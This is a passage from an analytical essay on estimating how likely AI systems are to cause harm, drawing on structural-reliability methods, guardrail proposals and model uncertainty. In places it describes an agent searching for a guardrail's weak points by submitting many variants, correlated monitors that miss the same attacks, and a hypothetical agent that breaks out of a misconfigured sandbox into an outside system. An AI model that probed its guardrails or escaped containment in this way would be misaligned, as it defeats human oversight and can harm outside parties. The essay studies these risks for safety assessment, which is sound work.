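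FORM's search needs distances and slopes, which words don't provide. An analyst could convert the random number behind each word choice into a standard normal variable, but a tiny change in one variable could then replace a word and alter everything after it, much as a new random seed did in the aircraft collision simulator. As in that simulator, the probability of the most likely harmful sequence also gives little information about the total probability of harm.

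The lack of an agreed distribution is more serious. Snow records at least show what ordinary winters are like, even if they don't settle the tail of the distribution. The requests an AI system receives depend on who uses it and how they adapt to it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want world models to include Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. For human behaviour, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and checking the specification against each one. This gives a worst case over the set, so the result depends on which behaviours the analyst includes. A narrow set may omit the real behaviour, and a very wide one may raise the bound on the probability of harm to 100%.

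Engineers also broadly agree on what a collapse is, while people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute for harm may track it closely in ordinary cases but diverge from it when a system optimises for the substitute, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Bengio and colleagues describe a version that more data can't fix. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when somebody records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit equally well and their relative weights don't change. If the recording fails, the wrong theory gains weight.

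The load a storm puts on a building doesn't depend on where the building is weakest, but an attacker will look for a guardrail's weak points, and so may an AI agent whose goal is easier to reach by a harmful route. Against such a search, the probability of failure under random use matters less than how much effort it takes to find a failure. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes 1 in 10,000 harmful actions. An agent that submits 10,000 independent variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and a more intelligent search would need fewer attempts. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems.

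### Which way the errors push a harm estimate

Curvature can make the estimate too high or too low, depending on how the safeguards combine. Suppose two independent safeguards each fail when their own standard normal variable exceeds 3, which has a probability of 1 in 741. If harm requires both to fail, the nearest failure point is at distance 4.24, and FORM gives 11 in a million, six times the true probability of 1.8 in a million. If either failure is enough to cause harm, FORM at one design point gives half the true probability. A linear estimate therefore tends to be too high when harm requires every layer of protection to fail, and too low when a system is safe only while all of several conditions hold.

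This comparison assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Two monitors built on the same language model might miss the same attacks, and the probability that both fail could then be close to 1 in 741 instead of 1 in 549,000. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes upper bounds on the probability that an agent violates a security policy, and these bounds hold for any correlation between the uncertain parts. If we know only each safeguard's own failure probability, no such bound could be lower than 1 in 741 here.

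Missing a failure region always lowers the estimate, because every region adds to the total. Suppose developers run an agent in a test environment they believe is sealed, but a configuration mistake gives the agent internet access, and it breaks into an outside company's system. If the developers had modeled the environment as sealed when estimating the probability of harm, they would have given that breach a probability of zero, and simulating more runs of the same sealed environment would not have changed the estimate.

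High dimension can also make an estimate too high or too low, as with the surfaces with 100 slight curvatures. For an AI system, there is some reason to expect underestimates, because developers adjust the system until it behaves well under test conditions. Moving away from those conditions in almost any direction is then more likely to reduce safety than to improve it. If the distance to harm is 5 under test conditions, and each of 100 small differences in deployment reduces it by 0.01 on average, the typical distance becomes 4 and harm is 110 times as likely. This is only a plausible tendency. Training under varied conditions would weaken it, and safeguards that become stricter in unfamiliar situations could reverse it.

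Selecting among designs adds to the underestimate. A developer who compares many designs and deploys the one with the lowest estimated risk will tend to choose one whose estimate happens to be too low.

### An example with two world models

Suppose an analyst has two world models for the same action. Model A has 99% of the weight and gives a harm probability of Φ(−5), about 1 in 3.5 million. Model B has 1% and gives Φ(−2), about 1 in 44. The total is

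0.99 × 0.000000287 + 0.01 × 0.0228 ≈ 0.00023.

This is about 2.3 in 10,000, or about 800 times the probability under model A. Model B accounts for 99.9% of it. Averaging the reliability indices instead would give 4.97, and so a harm probability of about 1 in 3 million, which hides almost all of the risk from model B.

Improving the calculation for model A is hardly worth the effort, because the total would fall by only 0.1% even if model A's harm probability were exactly zero. Reducing model B's weight to 0.1% would lower the total by a factor of ten.

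Reducing that weight requires evidence that distinguishes the models. B's weight would have to fall to about 1 in 79,000 for B to contribute no more than A. If the analyst could safely repeat the action under realistic conditions, about 290 independent trials without harm would be enough, because the probability of seeing no harm in that many trials is only about 1 in 800 under model B.

That seems like very few trials, and they are enough only because the list has two models. Suppose a third model, also with 1% of the weight, gives a harm probability of Φ(−3). It would keep about two thirds of its weight after the same 290 trials. The total probability of harm would then be about 1 in 100,000, still 34 times model A's figure. The two-model estimate looked precise because the list had no model with a harm probability between model A's and 1 in 44.

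Bengio and colleagues' two guardrails can give very different bounds in the original example. The guardrail for independent data selects model B, because 0.01 × Φ(−2) is far larger than 0.99 × Φ(−5), and sets the bound at 2.3%. The other includes model B only if α is at most 0.01. If both models started with equal prior weight and δ is 5%, the theorem allows α = 0.02. At that value, the guardrail keeps only model A and gives a bound of 1 in 3.5 million. If model B is true, that bound is 79,000 times too low. The theorem still holds, because this is among the 5% of cases in which the bound may fail.

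Model B can also stand for the possibility that the analysis behind model A is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write this as

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A now means that the argument is sound. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the total is just over one in a million. They cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do.

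Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already extremely small, almost any alternative value is higher, so unknown errors are more likely to have made it too low than too high. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, for which one physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the safety assessment has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, that chance accounts for nearly all of the upper limit on the risk. The risk itself may be well below this limit, because a disaster can still be unlikely when the safety argument is flawed. Estimating the risk therefore also requires the probability of disaster if the argument fails, which is usually very hard to judge.

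Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proven safe under the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 1,000 steps and ε of 1 in 1,000, this lower bound is only 37%. Raising it to 99.99% would require ε to be 1 in 10 million.

### Why imperfect numbers were good enough for structures

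Structural engineers have used notional probabilities for decades, and their buildings rarely collapse. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. FORM dates only from the 1970s, so much of this improvement may have had nothing to do with computed probabilities. A rate of 0.4% per decade would add up to about 2% over 50 years, nearly 300 times the Eurocode's target for homes and offices over that period. The structures and causes of failure differ, but the comparison gives no reason to think that good practice depended on accurate small probabilities.

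Engineers could manage without accurate probabilities partly because they build many similar structures, so errors shared by old and new designs tend to cancel when the designs are compared. Developers can also compare one version of an AI system with the next, but the new version may have abilities and connections that the old one lacked. Running a million copies of one model provides plenty of experience of ordinary use, but a single fault can appear in all the copies at once, whereas a weak beam usually threatens one building.

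Experience also accumulates slowly. If 1,000 comparable AI systems ran for a year without serious harm, an analyst could be 95% confident that the yearly probability was below about 0.3% per system. Showing with the same confidence that the systems met the Eurocode's one-year target for an office would take about 2.3 million system-years without serious harm, and the systems would have to stay comparable throughout.

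Safety margins carry over to AI better. Extra steel helps against many loads that the engineer never modelled. Denying an agent network access or limiting what it can change similarly blocks many routes to harm at once, if these restrictions work. A stricter threshold on the computed harm probability is a weaker margin because it relies on the estimate that may be wrong. It can also block so many harmless actions that the system is no longer useful.

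The engineering record therefore supports using rough numbers to compare similar systems, together with safety margins that don't depend on them. It gives much less support for deploying a new kind of system on the grounds that its computed risk is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that decision-makers often have no alternative to imprecise and contested probabilities. That is a good reason to publish an estimate, provided readers can see what it is based on.

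### What a published harm estimate should report

Anyone reporting the estimate should define the harmful event and state whether the probability covers one action, a year of use or the lifetime of a deployment. In the toy experiment, a risk that looked tolerable for one action became near-certain harm over 25 actions. If a person or another AI system judged which outcomes were harmful, readers also need the judge's error rates.

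The report should give the total harm probability and list each world model with its weight and its own harm probability. It should also assign some weight to the possibility that every listed model is wrong, and state a harm probability for that case. That weight and probability will be rough, so the report should show how the total changes as they vary. In the two-model example, doubling model B's weight doubles the total, while changing model A's harm probability from Φ(−5) to Φ(−6) barely affects it.

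The report should describe the method in the same detail, including how the analysts searched for ways to cause harm, which ones they found and which they left out. It should list sampling error separately from model error. If the result is an upper or lower bound, the report should state the condition that makes it one and how the analysts checked that condition. At least one check of the result should start from different assumptions, because two calculations that share a world model can agree and both be wrong.

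Analysts who estimate the probability of harm under random use should report a separate result for deliberate attack, including how much effort the testers spent and what access they had. They should also apply the procedure to past incidents, using only what they could have known beforehand, and publish the probabilities it would have given. The report should end by listing the system version, permissions and outside connections that the estimate assumes, so that anyone who changes them knows the estimate no longer applies.
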